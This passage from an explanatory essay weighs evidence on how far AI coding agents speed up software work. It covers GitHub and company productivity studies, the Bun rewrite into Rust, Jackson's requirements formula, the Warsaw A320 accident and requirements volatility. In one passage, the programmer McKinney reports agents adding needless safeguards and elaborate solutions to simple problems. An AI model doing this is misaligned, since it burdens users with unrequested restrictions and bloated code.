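But the two figures do not cover the same developers. Demirer and colleagues compare each developer's output with that person's own earlier output, so they had to exclude from the release estimate anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. This removes most of the sample. For Claude Code, for example, the commit estimate covers 17,346 adopters and the release estimate covers 2,800. The totals also add the effect of autocomplete on people who subscribed in 2022 to the effect of agents on people who adopted them in 2025. The release total includes no effect from autonomous agents, because these agents cannot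 publish a release.

Leaving out autocomplete and autonomous agents removes some of these problems. Supervised agents raised commits by 109 per cent and releases by 20 per cent, which gives an *a* of about 0.32. If accidental work is measured in lines of code instead of commits, the rise is 741 per cent and *a* falls to 0.19, more than a third lower. The figures also still come from different developers. Counting releases is a crude way to measure finished work, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each one without changing the count.

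The general pattern looks more reliable than any particular value of *a*. The researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software to run anywhere. After an initial burst of activity, the subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker raised them by about 23 per cent, far less than the supervised agents did. Lines per commit did not fall, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller commits.

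Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. At every stage, someone has to put further effort into what arrives from the previous stage, such as reviewing it or deciding what belongs together. They use an elasticity of substitution to describe how easily more incoming work can replace that effort. The elasticity is zero when the two must come in fixed proportions and grows as they become interchangeable. They fit their model to the autocomplete data and estimate it at 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort.

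Their model also gives a limit on the gain from unlimited automation. If the work coming into a stage grows without bound, the stage's output rises by a factor of at most (1 − θ) to the power σ/(σ − 1), where θ is the weight of the incoming work and σ is the elasticity. When σ is one half, this limit becomes 1/(1 − θ), which has the same form as Brooks's 1/(1 − *a*). With the fitted values, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the limit is 1.59, compared with four if σ were one half. Across all five stages between lines of code and releases, the same values imply that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent.

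That is even less than Brooks's arithmetic would suggest, partly because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Brooks's calculation assumes programmers can spend the hours they save on whatever work remains. Demirer and colleagues admit that real developers rearrange their work too, and call their production model highly stylised. Releases rose by 20 per cent with supervised agents, more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. The researchers think this is because agents also help with commits and pull requests, and they expect the bottleneck to move to later stages as the tools improve. If so, some of the work that seemed in 2022 to need a human could be automated by 2025. The developers they studied adopted the tools before the end of 2025, so even the newer estimates mostly miss the effect of the models released in 2026.

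A released program may go unused. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have the time and attention to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. In either case, a calculation of the gains that ends with the release leaves out the users whom the app's maker presumably wanted.

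An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), found a still wider gap between AI's share of the code and the gain in output. It estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly output of code contributions by 3.6 per cent. If writing functions were the whole job and AI had done its 29 per cent in no time, the formula would allow a rise of about 41 per cent. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much work it saves, at least for the tools available by mid-2025.

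### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full record of one company before and after it turned to AI, which the GitHub study lacked. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on staff spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound and not as typical of the industry.

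Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests opened per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of the rise is due to AI, because other things at the company changed over the same period. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that using AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet adopted it, gave increases of between 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

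If a pull request were a complete piece of work and AI sped up only its accidental part, a gain of 1.46 times would require the accidental share, *a*, to be at least 0.32. A gain of 2.09 times would require it to be at least 0.52, slightly more than Brooks's estimate allows.

That reading fails because the formula treats the rest of the work as constant, while at the company it grew with the code, since every pull request brought something new to check. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The company kept up partly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Some of the measured speed-up therefore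 came from cutting or automating the work after the coding, and the formula can't be used to attribute that part to faster coding.

It is hard to tell whether those checks were worth keeping. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of repairs within two weeks. These signs are rough, as He and colleagues stress, and would miss slow damage to the program's structure. Pull requests also got larger, and the number that added features more than doubled, which suggests that engineers were not simply inflating the number of pull requests. But the researchers did not measure what the added code did for the company's customers.

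The gain was much smaller in older projects. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in projects the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference. Still, the result fits the experience of the programmer Wes McKinney, who applies Brooks's division to his own work with agents. He says agents have made accidental complexity almost no problem, but he also describes how they create more of it by adding needless safeguards and elaborate solutions to simple problems. When two of his projects approached 100,000 lines, the agents began to struggle with the amount of code they had written.

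If McKinney is right, the accidental share can rise again after an agent has reduced it, because the code the agent generates becomes part of later tasks. The agent's speed on the next change depends on how well it designed the last one. McKinney is describing his own projects, and he hesitates to bet on whether agents will stay limited in this way, since the models are improving quickly. He is more confident that working out what to build will remain hard, even with a flawless coding agent. The bulky code is mainly a result of carelessness rather than confinement, since an agent can tidy a program's structure without contact with its users.

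### Porting Bun

The most dramatic speed-up comes from a task in which earlier work had already settled what to build. Bun runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in a year, without AI, in the language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move the whole program to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in the model's success.

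The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to the rest. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked in parallel. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, looked for errors. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and at the end nothing compiled. Much of the remaining time went on making the new program compile and pass its tests.

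Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year for the same rewrite. If he is right, the agents cut the calendar time to about a thirty-third, which under the formula requires an accidental share of at least 97 per cent. That is close to what Luu claimed for his log files and far above Brooks's half. But the year is only Sumner's estimate, and the 11 days exclude later work, since he planned to make the translated code safer and more natural Rust after the next version came out.

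Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June and that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found traces of an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

Sumner had a complete answer to what the program should do, unlike the GitHub developers and the company's engineers. He told the agents to change Bun's behaviour as little as possible, and whenever the guide left something open, the Zig code showed what the Rust code had to do. Bun's test suite, which had about a million checks, was written in a third language, so it could test the new program exactly as it had tested the old one. The agents could therefore find most of their mistakes without asking a user, and Sumner could spend his time watching the process and correcting it when it went wrong. Early on, for instance, several copies of the model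 interfered with one another's work through the shared version control system, so he had them rewrite their instructions to forbid the commands responsible.

This makes a port about the best case for a confined AI programmer. The agents needed the old code, the tests and a place to run them. They met almost no world-facing difficulty because Sumner and Bun's users had dealt with it over the previous five years. Each time a bug report led to a new test, a machine could check a little more of what users wanted.

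An agent could port the clinic's reminder program in the same way if the receptionist had spent two years reporting wrong numbers, shared phones and triple messages, and a programmer had turned each report into a rule and a test. It could then move the whole program to another language in an afternoon without knowing anything about the patients. In the program's first week, none of those rules exist, so the agent can only quickly implement the original instruction to text each patient 24 hours before a visit.

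## Why is correct code not enough to meet a requirement?

The clinic's program can pass every test and still leave the doctors waiting, because the tests cover what the program sends, but the manager wants to change what patients do. The British software engineer Michael Jackson, who worked on this gap from the 1970s onwards, argued in his keynote address *The World and the Machine* (1995) that developers have to balance their interest in the machine against their interest in the world it serves, and that their work suffers when they don't.

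### The machine and its surroundings

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) uses "machine" to mean the computers that developers program to satisfy the requirements. The environment, or world, is the part of reality that the machine interacts with and where people observe and judge its effects. The clinic's environment includes the patients, their phones, the receptionist and the morning bus.

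The machine and the world can affect each other only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. In his main example, a lift, the program switching on the motor is a shared event, but a passenger giving up waiting and walking away happens only in the world. At the clinic, the machine shares in passing a text to the phone company but not in the patient reading it.

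Customers usually care about events in which the machine has no part. Jackson explains that a machine can bring these events about by relying on chains of cause and effect that already exist in the world. To bring a lift up to a floor, the program starts the motor and waits. When the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, a sensor comes on and the program switches the motor off. The car rises another 8 inches before it halts, so it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The program never measures that last stretch. If wear in the equipment let the car run on for 11 inches, the program would still be correct, but passengers would face a step of 2.75 inches.

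Some requirements cannot be met by any program because nothing connects the program to the events the requirement describes. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can satisfy this requirement. Meeting it would require changing the lift itself, which Jackson calls environment engineering and places outside software development.

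### The relation between world, specification and requirement

Jackson and his colleague Pamela Zave turned these ideas into a short formula, which they published in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave later summed up the paper's message about requirements by saying that the environment "is the only thing". Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

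W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S the specification and W the world assumptions. S mentions only shared phenomena, while W describes how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does. Jackson's 1997 article uses E, for environment, instead of W. The sign ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be deduced from the statements on its left. So if the world is as W describes and the machine satisfies S, R will be true.

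R and S express wishes, while W makes a claim about facts. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, Van Lamsweerde points out that people can negotiate or weaken a requirement but not a fact. Jackson also insists that all the knowledge of the environment used in the deduction appear in W, where somebody can check it.

For the clinic, the formula could look like this:

- R: Fewer patients miss their appointments.
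- S: The machine sends a text to the number on file 24 hours before each visit.
- W1: The number on file belongs to a phone that the patient carries.
- W2: Patients read their texts within a day.
- W3: Most patients who miss a visit have forgotten it, and would come if someone reminded them.

By S and W1, the text reaches the patient's phone. By W2, the patient reads it before the visit. By W3, most of the patients who would have missed a visit now come, so R follows.

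Suppose patients had been missing 100 visits a month. In 60 of those cases the number on file is out of date, so W1 is false. In another 30 the patient reads the text but has no bus to the clinic, so W3 is false. The program meets S but prevents only ten of the 100 missed visits. The deduction is still valid, but its premises are false in the other 90 cases, so it guarantees nothing about R.

The formula also shows how much of this work an AI could do inside a sandbox. Jackson wants S to contain enough information for programmers to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment, or even the customer's requirement. He meant this to divide the work between people who know the business and people who know computers, but it would also suit a confined coding agent. If somebody also wrote down R and W, the agent could check the deduction and report, for instance, that it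 fails without W3.

However, someone has to ring the patients to find out whether W1 is true. An AI trained on large amounts of text might well suspect that phone numbers go out of date, and could list W1 as doubtful. That would be useful, because checking requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field, according to a survey of the research, *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025). But the AI could not tell from general knowledge that the figure at this clinic is 60 out of 100.

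Van Lamsweerde describes a more systematic way to look for false assumptions. Engineers suppose that each assumption is false and work out what could make it so. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to set off. An air conditioner also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the handbrake could come off when the driver doesn't want to move. An AI could probably find this conflict in the car's technical documents. Van Lamsweerde leaves experts in the field to judge how likely and serious each such condition is.

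The formula is less exact in practice than it looks. Programmers can treat a computer as a formal system because engineers built it to behave as its manual describes. Words about the world are vaguer, and Jackson thinks almost any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. The clinic would have to decide whether a patient who calls to cancel ten minutes before a visit has missed it. Until somebody settles such questions, neither a person nor an AI can tell whether R is true.

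### Nine seconds on the runway at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) explains how the braking systems worked and why they started late.

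Besides wheel brakes, the aircraft had ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust against the direction of travel. Using either in the air is dangerous, which is presumably why the aircraft's automatic systems released them only when sensors indicated that it had landed. The systems released the reversers only if a load of at least 6,300 kilograms was compressing the shock absorbers on each main landing gear. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

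In the formula, R was the requirement that the pilots be able to use these devices once the aircraft was on the runway. S was the rule about the sensors. For the reversers, W included the assumption that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both main landing gears.

Air traffic control had warned the crew of sudden changes in the wind, so they came in about 20 knots faster than normal, which Lufthansa's manual allowed if the runway was long enough. They also tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still produced considerable lift, and the left shock absorber did not compress enough for the spoilers and reversers to start working until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes took about another four seconds. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers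 and reversers, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The commission found the aircraft serviceable and reported no fault in its computers. As far as the report shows, the braking logic did what its designers had specified, but one of their assumptions about the world was false for nine seconds.

Van Lamsweerde credits Jackson with making the accident an example in requirements engineering, but names a different false assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, tyres can slide on a film of water (aquaplaning), and the wheels then turn too slowly or not at all. The commission thought aquaplaning had probably affected the aircraft from the beginning of its run. But the reversers did not depend on wheel speed, so the left shock absorber can explain why they were late and aquaplaning cannot. Whichever assumption is used, the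 failure has the same form as the clinic's.

A false assumption was only part of the cause of the accident. The commission attributed it to the crew's decisions, since they landed too fast, too far along the runway and with too much wind behind them, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It listed the design of the braking system as another influence on their actions. But the pilots were also part of the environment. The commission would have expected an aircraft of that weight to touch down at about 130 knots, and the right landing gear touched down at about 150.

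The commission recommended that Airbus look into letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, whatever the sensors indicated. That would change S so that R depended on the pilots correctly judging that they had landed, rather than on the shock absorbers. At Warsaw, the pilots wrongly believed that both landing gears were on the ground. A new specification can replace one assumption with a safer one, but it rarely eliminates assumptions.

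Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, argues that most failures of critical systems have causes other than a program's failure to satisfy a formal specification. Ordinary programming mistakes can kill people too, and his 1997 article gives the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example. Better coding, by people or by AI, would help prevent accidents like that, but at Warsaw a flawless program written to the same specification would still have waited nine seconds.

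### Shaw on fitness for purpose

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, based her keynote at the FSE 2026 software engineering conference on Jackson's distinction. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that software engineers have focused too much on whether code is correct. She would rather ask how confident they can be that a system is fit for its purpose. Her scheme has four correspondences that developers should establish, going from the need down to the individual pieces of code. The table applies them to the clinic.

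| What has to correspond | Question at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Need and requirement | If fewer patients miss appointments, do more sick people get seen? |
| Requirement and system specification | Will texting the number on file reduce missed appointments? |
| System specification and system | Does the installed system send each text on time? |
| Code specification and code | Does the part that finds tomorrow's visits find them all? |

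Shaw considers the second row particularly hard, because whoever checks it has to understand both the world and the machine. Her example simplifies a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described in 1986. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding small amounts of a catalyst, which speeds up the reaction. The requirement for emergencies was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The engineers who wrote it meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers took "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer opened the valve, so the program left it open, and the reactor overheated.

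This failure differs from the one at the clinic because everyone presumably knew how the reactor worked, including that an open valve would make the reaction stronger. In the formula, W was true and the program satisfied S as the programmers understood it, but R did not follow from W and that reading of S. Someone who had written down all three statements could have found the mistake at a desk, and so could an AI with the same information. The programmers' tests would probably have missed it, because anyone who read the sentence as they did would have tested whether the valve stayed where it was.

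Shaw worries that AI tools make this kind of mistake easier by going directly from a request in ordinary language to running code. Nobody then checks that a specification faithfully expresses the requirement, and there may not even be a specification. She does not measure how often this causes trouble. A user could reduce the risk by asking the AI to write out S and W before writing any code. Shaw adds that much of the relevant context is unwritten on both sides, so AI systems learn only from the "digital shadows" it leaves in records.

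Even within the machine, correct code is sometimes not enough, because systems also depend on data. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. According to Shaw's paraphrase of the company's initial analysis, CrowdStrike had validated the code in February and had since released only data. A confined AI could probably have found the fault by loading the file on a test computer. The clinic's phone numbers are also data, but the AI could not detect an out-of-date number this way, because it looks exactly like a current one.

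Shaw wants developers to decide how much confidence each important property needs, not to prove every correspondence. The decision depends on how much harm a failure would do and how likely a person is to notice the problem in time to intervene. The clinic can tolerate some wrong numbers, but an airline cannot have many aircraft whose brakes start late.

She proposes keeping track of what people know in records called credentials. Each entry gives a property, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. In her example, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds 90 per cent of the time. A benchmark gives a delay of 8 milliseconds, plus or minus 2, with high credibility, while observation gives 9, plus or minus 5, with low credibility. The clinic could record W1 in the same way, with one entry for the share of working numbers it needs and another for the share the receptionist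 found. A coding agent could then use what the receptionist learned, but it would still depend on her to learn it.

### How much of the world a program depends on

The computer scientist Meir Lehman (1980) divided programs into three types, which help to show how far these examples apply to software in general. The first type has a specification that completely defines a correct result. The second solves a real problem that is too complicated to capture or compute in full, so it works with an approximation. The third is part of a human activity and changes that activity by being used.

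A sorting routine belongs to the first type. Its specification is to return the same items in order, and its user wants nothing more, so R and S are almost the same statement. W contains little more than the assumption that the computer works. A coding agent can establish almost everything that matters about such a routine inside the sandbox. Jackson (2019), in *How To Program If You Cannot*, similarly distinguishes tasks such as factorising a whole number, where the problem itself is formal, from software for passenger lifts or chemical plants.

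A weather-forecasting program is an example of the second type. Its equations simplify the atmosphere, and W includes the assumptions that the simplification is good enough and that the instruments read correctly. Correct code cannot make up for a bad simplification, so somebody has to compare the forecasts with the weather. But the comparison can use recorded measurements copied into a sandbox, and the forecast does not affect the weather.

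The clinic's program is of the third type. Its W covers what patients do with their phones, why they miss visits and how staff keep records. Claims that correct code is not enough therefore apply strongly to the clinic's program, less to the forecast and hardly at all to the sorting routine.

The same code can also depend on more assumptions when people put it to a new use. If the clinic sorts its waiting list by the date each patient first called, the sorting routine is still correct. But whether this order gets the sickest patients seen soonest depends on how early they tend to call, which the code doesn't determine.

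A confined AI can sometimes do the work even when W is large, because Jackson's "world" can consist of other software. He gives the example of an operating system's kernel, the central program that shares out the computer's resources. For its developers, the environment is the rest of the computer and the programs that run on it. An agent could test many assumptions about this environment by running those programs. Similarly, other programs make up much of Bun's environment, and the agents that moved Bun from Zig to Rust had the old tests, which recorded what those programs relied on. Confinement becomes a problem when W concerns people and things outside the computer.

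We also can't infer *w*, the world-facing share of the time that limits how much a confined agent can speed up a project, from a program's type. One embedded program may depend on hundreds of facts that everybody knows and take little effort to get right, while another may depend on a single doubtful fact that takes months to check.

### Programs that change their own assumptions

Installing an embedded program also changes the world that its designers studied, so Jackson says that W has to describe the environment as it will be when the system is in use. That makes W partly a prediction, and he thinks predictions about traffic patterns or people's habits and skills are especially hard. If a prediction is wrong, W contains a false statement, even if that statement was true when it was written.

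Suppose the clinic corrects its phone numbers and the reminders begin to work. Most patients used to write their visits on a calendar, but after a year of reliable texts many have stopped because they rely on the texts instead. One day the phone company's service fails, and more patients miss their visits than on any day before the clinic had the program. When the programmer wrote the specification, a patient who received no text would usually remember anyway, but the program's reliability changed that.

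Other software can come to depend on a program in the same way. Shaw relates a case from a keynote by Lewis Binns, whose software measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. His component collected data that he intended only for internal use. When the manufacturing process changed, he changed the data, and people elsewhere complained because their systems relied on it. Even fixing a fault could cause problems, because other users might already have corrected for it, and their corrections would then push the results too far the other way.

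In his method, van Lamsweerde asks engineers to study the world as it is and as it will be with the machine in it. Often he also asks them to plan for later versions, for example by considering what drivers will want once they are used to an automatic handbrake. He notes that engineers rarely know at the start where the boundary between machine and world should lie. The handbrake could respond to a button, a spoken command or the machine's own inference that the driver wants to leave. The last option automates more but adds assumptions about how drivers behave.

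The clinic could also move its boundary. If the program asked patients to confirm each visit by text, their replies would become shared phenomena, and the program could give the receptionist a list of everyone who had not answered. The program would no longer depend on every phone number being right, but it would depend on the receptionist working through the list. It would also receive daily information about patients that the original version did not have. An agent could write either version from a specification without contacting anybody. Somebody would still have to notice if patients began to confirm out of habit and then stay at home. If the clinic gave the agent R instead of S, noticing this would become part of the agent's task.

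## Why can requirements not be settled in advance and written down?

If the clinic had known about the old phone numbers, the shared phone and the bus, it could have put all three in the specification before programming began. A confined agent could then have built the right program at the first attempt. Many software projects have tried to work roughly this way. In the waterfall model, a team finishes and signs off the requirements, then designs the program, writes it and tests it. This approach runs into problems because requirements keep changing during the work, and because clients and users leave much of what they know and want unsaid.

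### How much requirements change

Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed people on 17 large projects and singled out three problems that harmed productivity and quality: few of the staff knew much about the field the software was for, requirements fluctuated and conflicted, and communication kept breaking down. The computer scientist Ralph Johnson writes on a wiki page of the same title that most of the systems were military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more. He quotes a remark from the study that somebody had to spend a hundred million dollars "to get that knowledge in my head", and its finding that designers needed descriptions of how people would use the system, which customers seldom passed on.

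Easterbrook (1991), in *Handling Conflict Between Domain Descriptions With Computer-Supported Negotiation*, explains that requirements fluctuate and conflict because organisations and markets change during a project and the software's future users have different goals. Both causes have plenty of time to take effect over five years, so requirements may fluctuate and conflict less in small projects than in projects of that length.

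Researchers measure how much requirements change by calculating requirements volatility, the number of requirements added, deleted or modified in a period, divided by the total. *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) measures it for one release of a large product at a company it calls Global Development Systems. The product had about eight million lines of code, and its customers were software developers. Around 180 developers in Australia and New Zealand worked on the release for 16 months under a waterfall plan, while managers in the United States set the product's direction.

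Staff submitted 78 change requests, of which 86 per cent concerned the product and the rest concerned plans for development and testing. Forty-two requests changed requirements. Volatility rose from 6.9 per cent in April 2002 to 16.85 per cent in May, when reviews of the requirements were finishing and design was starting. It then stayed between 4 and 7 per cent a month until August, before falling to about 1 per cent and reaching zero in November. The peak came when people read what they had written, so finishing the document itself caused changes.

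Nurmuliani and colleagues give an overall volatility of 6 per cent and call it tolerable. That figure is close to the monthly average for the seven months in which anything changed. It is not the share of requirements that had changed by the end, since the monthly values add up to about 41 per cent.

They name three main causes: changes in what the market and customers wanted, developers' growing understanding of the product, and company policy. Their counts include 37 requests that each made a single type of change. Twenty-one added requirements, eight deleted them, and eight modified them, mostly by rewording for clarity. The most common reason, given for 12 of the 37, was to improve the design. Another six enhanced the product's functions, four followed from product strategy, and only two supplied a requirement that the team had missed.

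Those 12 design improvements came mostly from engineers who were studying the product or reviewing one another's documents, and a confined agent could do much of that without meeting a customer. So about a third of the requests reflect the difficulty of design more than the difficulty of dealing with the outside world. But this is a single release, and its engineers were building tools for people like themselves. A program for patients would probably produce a different mix of requests. The request forms also contained little information about why people wanted each change, so the sorting by reason is partly guesswork.

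### Tracing two well-known figures

Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues (2008), in *Requirements Change*, report that on average between 20 and 53 per cent of a project's original requirements change before it ends. They take the lower figure from a 1996 article on "requirements creep" by the software consultant Capers Jones, and the higher from the 1995 *CHAOS Report* by the Standish Group, a research firm.

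The 53 per cent figure is uncertain because it closely matches a well-known number in the *CHAOS Report*. The *CHAOS Report* classed 52.7 per cent of software projects as "challenged", meaning that they finished late, over budget or with fewer features than planned. The match suggests that this share of projects may have been misreported as a share of requirements.

Standish's data also have well-known critics. In 2006 Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold pointed out that the average cost overrun in the 1995 report was far higher than in other surveys, and that Standish had not properly explained how it chose its projects. Laurens Eveleens and Chris Verhoef argued in 2010 that Standish's definition of success mainly measures how well firms forecast, so a firm can look better by padding its estimates. Neither criticism concerns changes to requirements, but together they make the 53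 per cent figure weak evidence.

Some arithmetic shows what monthly rates these totals would imply. Suppose that a random 1 per cent of requirements changes each month. After one month 99 per cent are untouched, after two months 0.99 × 0.99 of them are, and so on. If *v* is the monthly rate, the share that has changed at least once after *n* months is

1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ

With *v* at 1 per cent and *n* at 24, this gives 21 per cent, close to Jones's figure. To reach 53 per cent in the same time, *v* would have to be about 3.1 per cent a month. If the changes at Global Development Systems had fallen at random, about 35 per cent of its requirements would have changed at least once.

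That last number is probably too high. Changes tend to cluster, so a team may rewrite one disputed requirement five times and never touch most of the others. And more than half of the 37 requests were additions, which raise volatility without changing any original requirement.

Davis and colleagues also cite Edward Yourdon and Ralph Young, in whose experience projects run late or over budget once changes to requirements exceed half to one per cent a month. The release at Global Development Systems averaged about six times the upper end of that range. The threshold may be too strict, or the companies may have counted differently, since one team may record as ten requirements what another records as one.

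For a confined agent, the number of requirements matters as much as the rate at which they change. If 1 per cent change each month, a clinic with 50 requirements has one change every two months, and the manager can tell the agent about it in a short message. A hospital network with 5,000 requirements has 50 changes a month and needs people whose regular job is to collect them, settle what they mean and pass them on.

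### Why freezing the document can raise the risk

Managers have good reason to dislike these changes. Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002), in *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, surveyed 430 Australian companies and received usable answers about 52 projects. Projects with more volatile requirements were less likely to finish on time or within budget, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both correlations are moderate, and respondents answered from memory, so those who remembered a project as a disaster may well have remembered its requirements as unstable too.

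The survey's measure of volatility covered disagreement among users as well as changes of mind. Respondents reported a high level of change during requirements analysis, and requirements also changed after users saw an early prototype. Zowghi and Nurmuliani regard change before sign-off as constructive, because people are still discovering what they want, but change after sign-off as possibly destructive. A manager who reads this may decide to freeze the document at sign-off.

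Six years later the same two researchers joined Alan Davis and Sooyong Park to argue against that conclusion. They define a requirement as an item in a document that describes how the desired system should behave from the outside. The requirement can change only when somebody edits the document, but the need behind it and people's perceptions of that need can change without any edit.

Davis and colleagues combine these possibilities in a grid of eight cases. The table applies it to the clinic.

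| Need changes? | Perception changes? | Document changes? | Example at the clinic | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The morning bus stops, staff hear of it, and the manager adds an offer of afternoon visits. | The document follows the need. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Staff hear about the bus, but the manager allows no changes until the program is finished. | The project ignores a known need. |
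| Yes | No | Yes | Nobody hears about the bus, but the manager rewords the texts because she dislikes the old wording. | The change is capricious. |
| Yes | No | No | Nobody hears about the bus and nothing changes. | The team cannot respond to what it does not know. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The manager sees another clinic's app and orders one that no patient needs. | The change is capricious. |
| No | Yes | No | She sees the app and decides against it. | The document rightly stays the same. |
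| No | No | Yes | A new programmer adds features to impress colleagues. | The change is capricious. |
| No | No | No | Nothing happens. | The document rightly stays the same. |

Freezing the document prevents the three capricious cases, but it also moves every case in the first row to the second. If a random 1 per cent of the clinic's needs changed each month and the manager froze the document for two years, 21 per cent of it would be out of date when the program arrived, even if the project was punctual, cheap and free of bugs.

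Davis and colleagues express this as two kinds of cost. The cost to develop a system depends on *R*, the size and complexity of the documented requirements, and on Δ*R*, the changes to them. Anyone can reduce that cost by asking for less and refusing changes. The cost to satisfy the customer, *C*ₛ, depends on two further quantities:

*C*ₛ ~ *R*, Δ*R*, δ(*R*, *N*), δ(Δ*R*, Δ*N*)

*N* stands for the needs, Δ*N* for changes in them, and δ for the mismatch between the two bracketed terms. Freezing the requirements makes Δ*R* zero, which lowers the cost of development. But if the needs keep changing, the last mismatch grows. In the paper's terms, the freeze lowers the risk to the project and raises the risk to the product.

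The argument is about the direction of these effects. The paper offers no measurements, and its graphs have no scales. The grid also misses an important case. When the clinic's receptionist learns that a family shares one phone, the staff's perception of the family's need improves, but the need itself has not changed. If the manager then corrects the document, the grid classes her correction as capricious. The formula handles the case better, because the correction reduces δ(*R*, *N*), the mismatch that was there from the start. Elsewhere, the paper calls it folly to avoid practices such as prototyping merely because they bring new requirements to light.

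Their advice to let the document change in proportion to the needs is also hard to follow in practice, because nobody has a running count of changes in needs. The document looks the same in the fourth row of the table, where the clinic's patients are stranded, as it does in the last row, where all is well. An agent that sees only the document and the code cannot tell these cases apart.

Coding agents weaken one argument for freezing requirements, because they make late changes to the code easier. In many companies that argument had already become less persuasive. Dasanayake, Aaramaa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* that agile teams, which deliver software in short cycles and revise it as they go, welcome changed requirements even late in a project. But easier changes reduce the mismatch between software and needs only if teams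 make the right changes.

Dasanayake and colleagues interviewed 15 software professionals from different teams at a European company about the causes of requirements volatility. They identified poor communication, information distorted on its way to the teams, and dependence on outside parties. The first two causes suggest that much of the volatility arises because the people building the software learn late or incorrectly what someone else already knew it had to do, rather than because the world changes.

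### What people could say but do not

Brooks's remark that clients do not know what they want covers three situations that call for different remedies. A client may know something but not mention it, may know it but be unable to put it into words, or may not have decided. Researchers often use "tacit knowledge" for the first two, meaning knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot.

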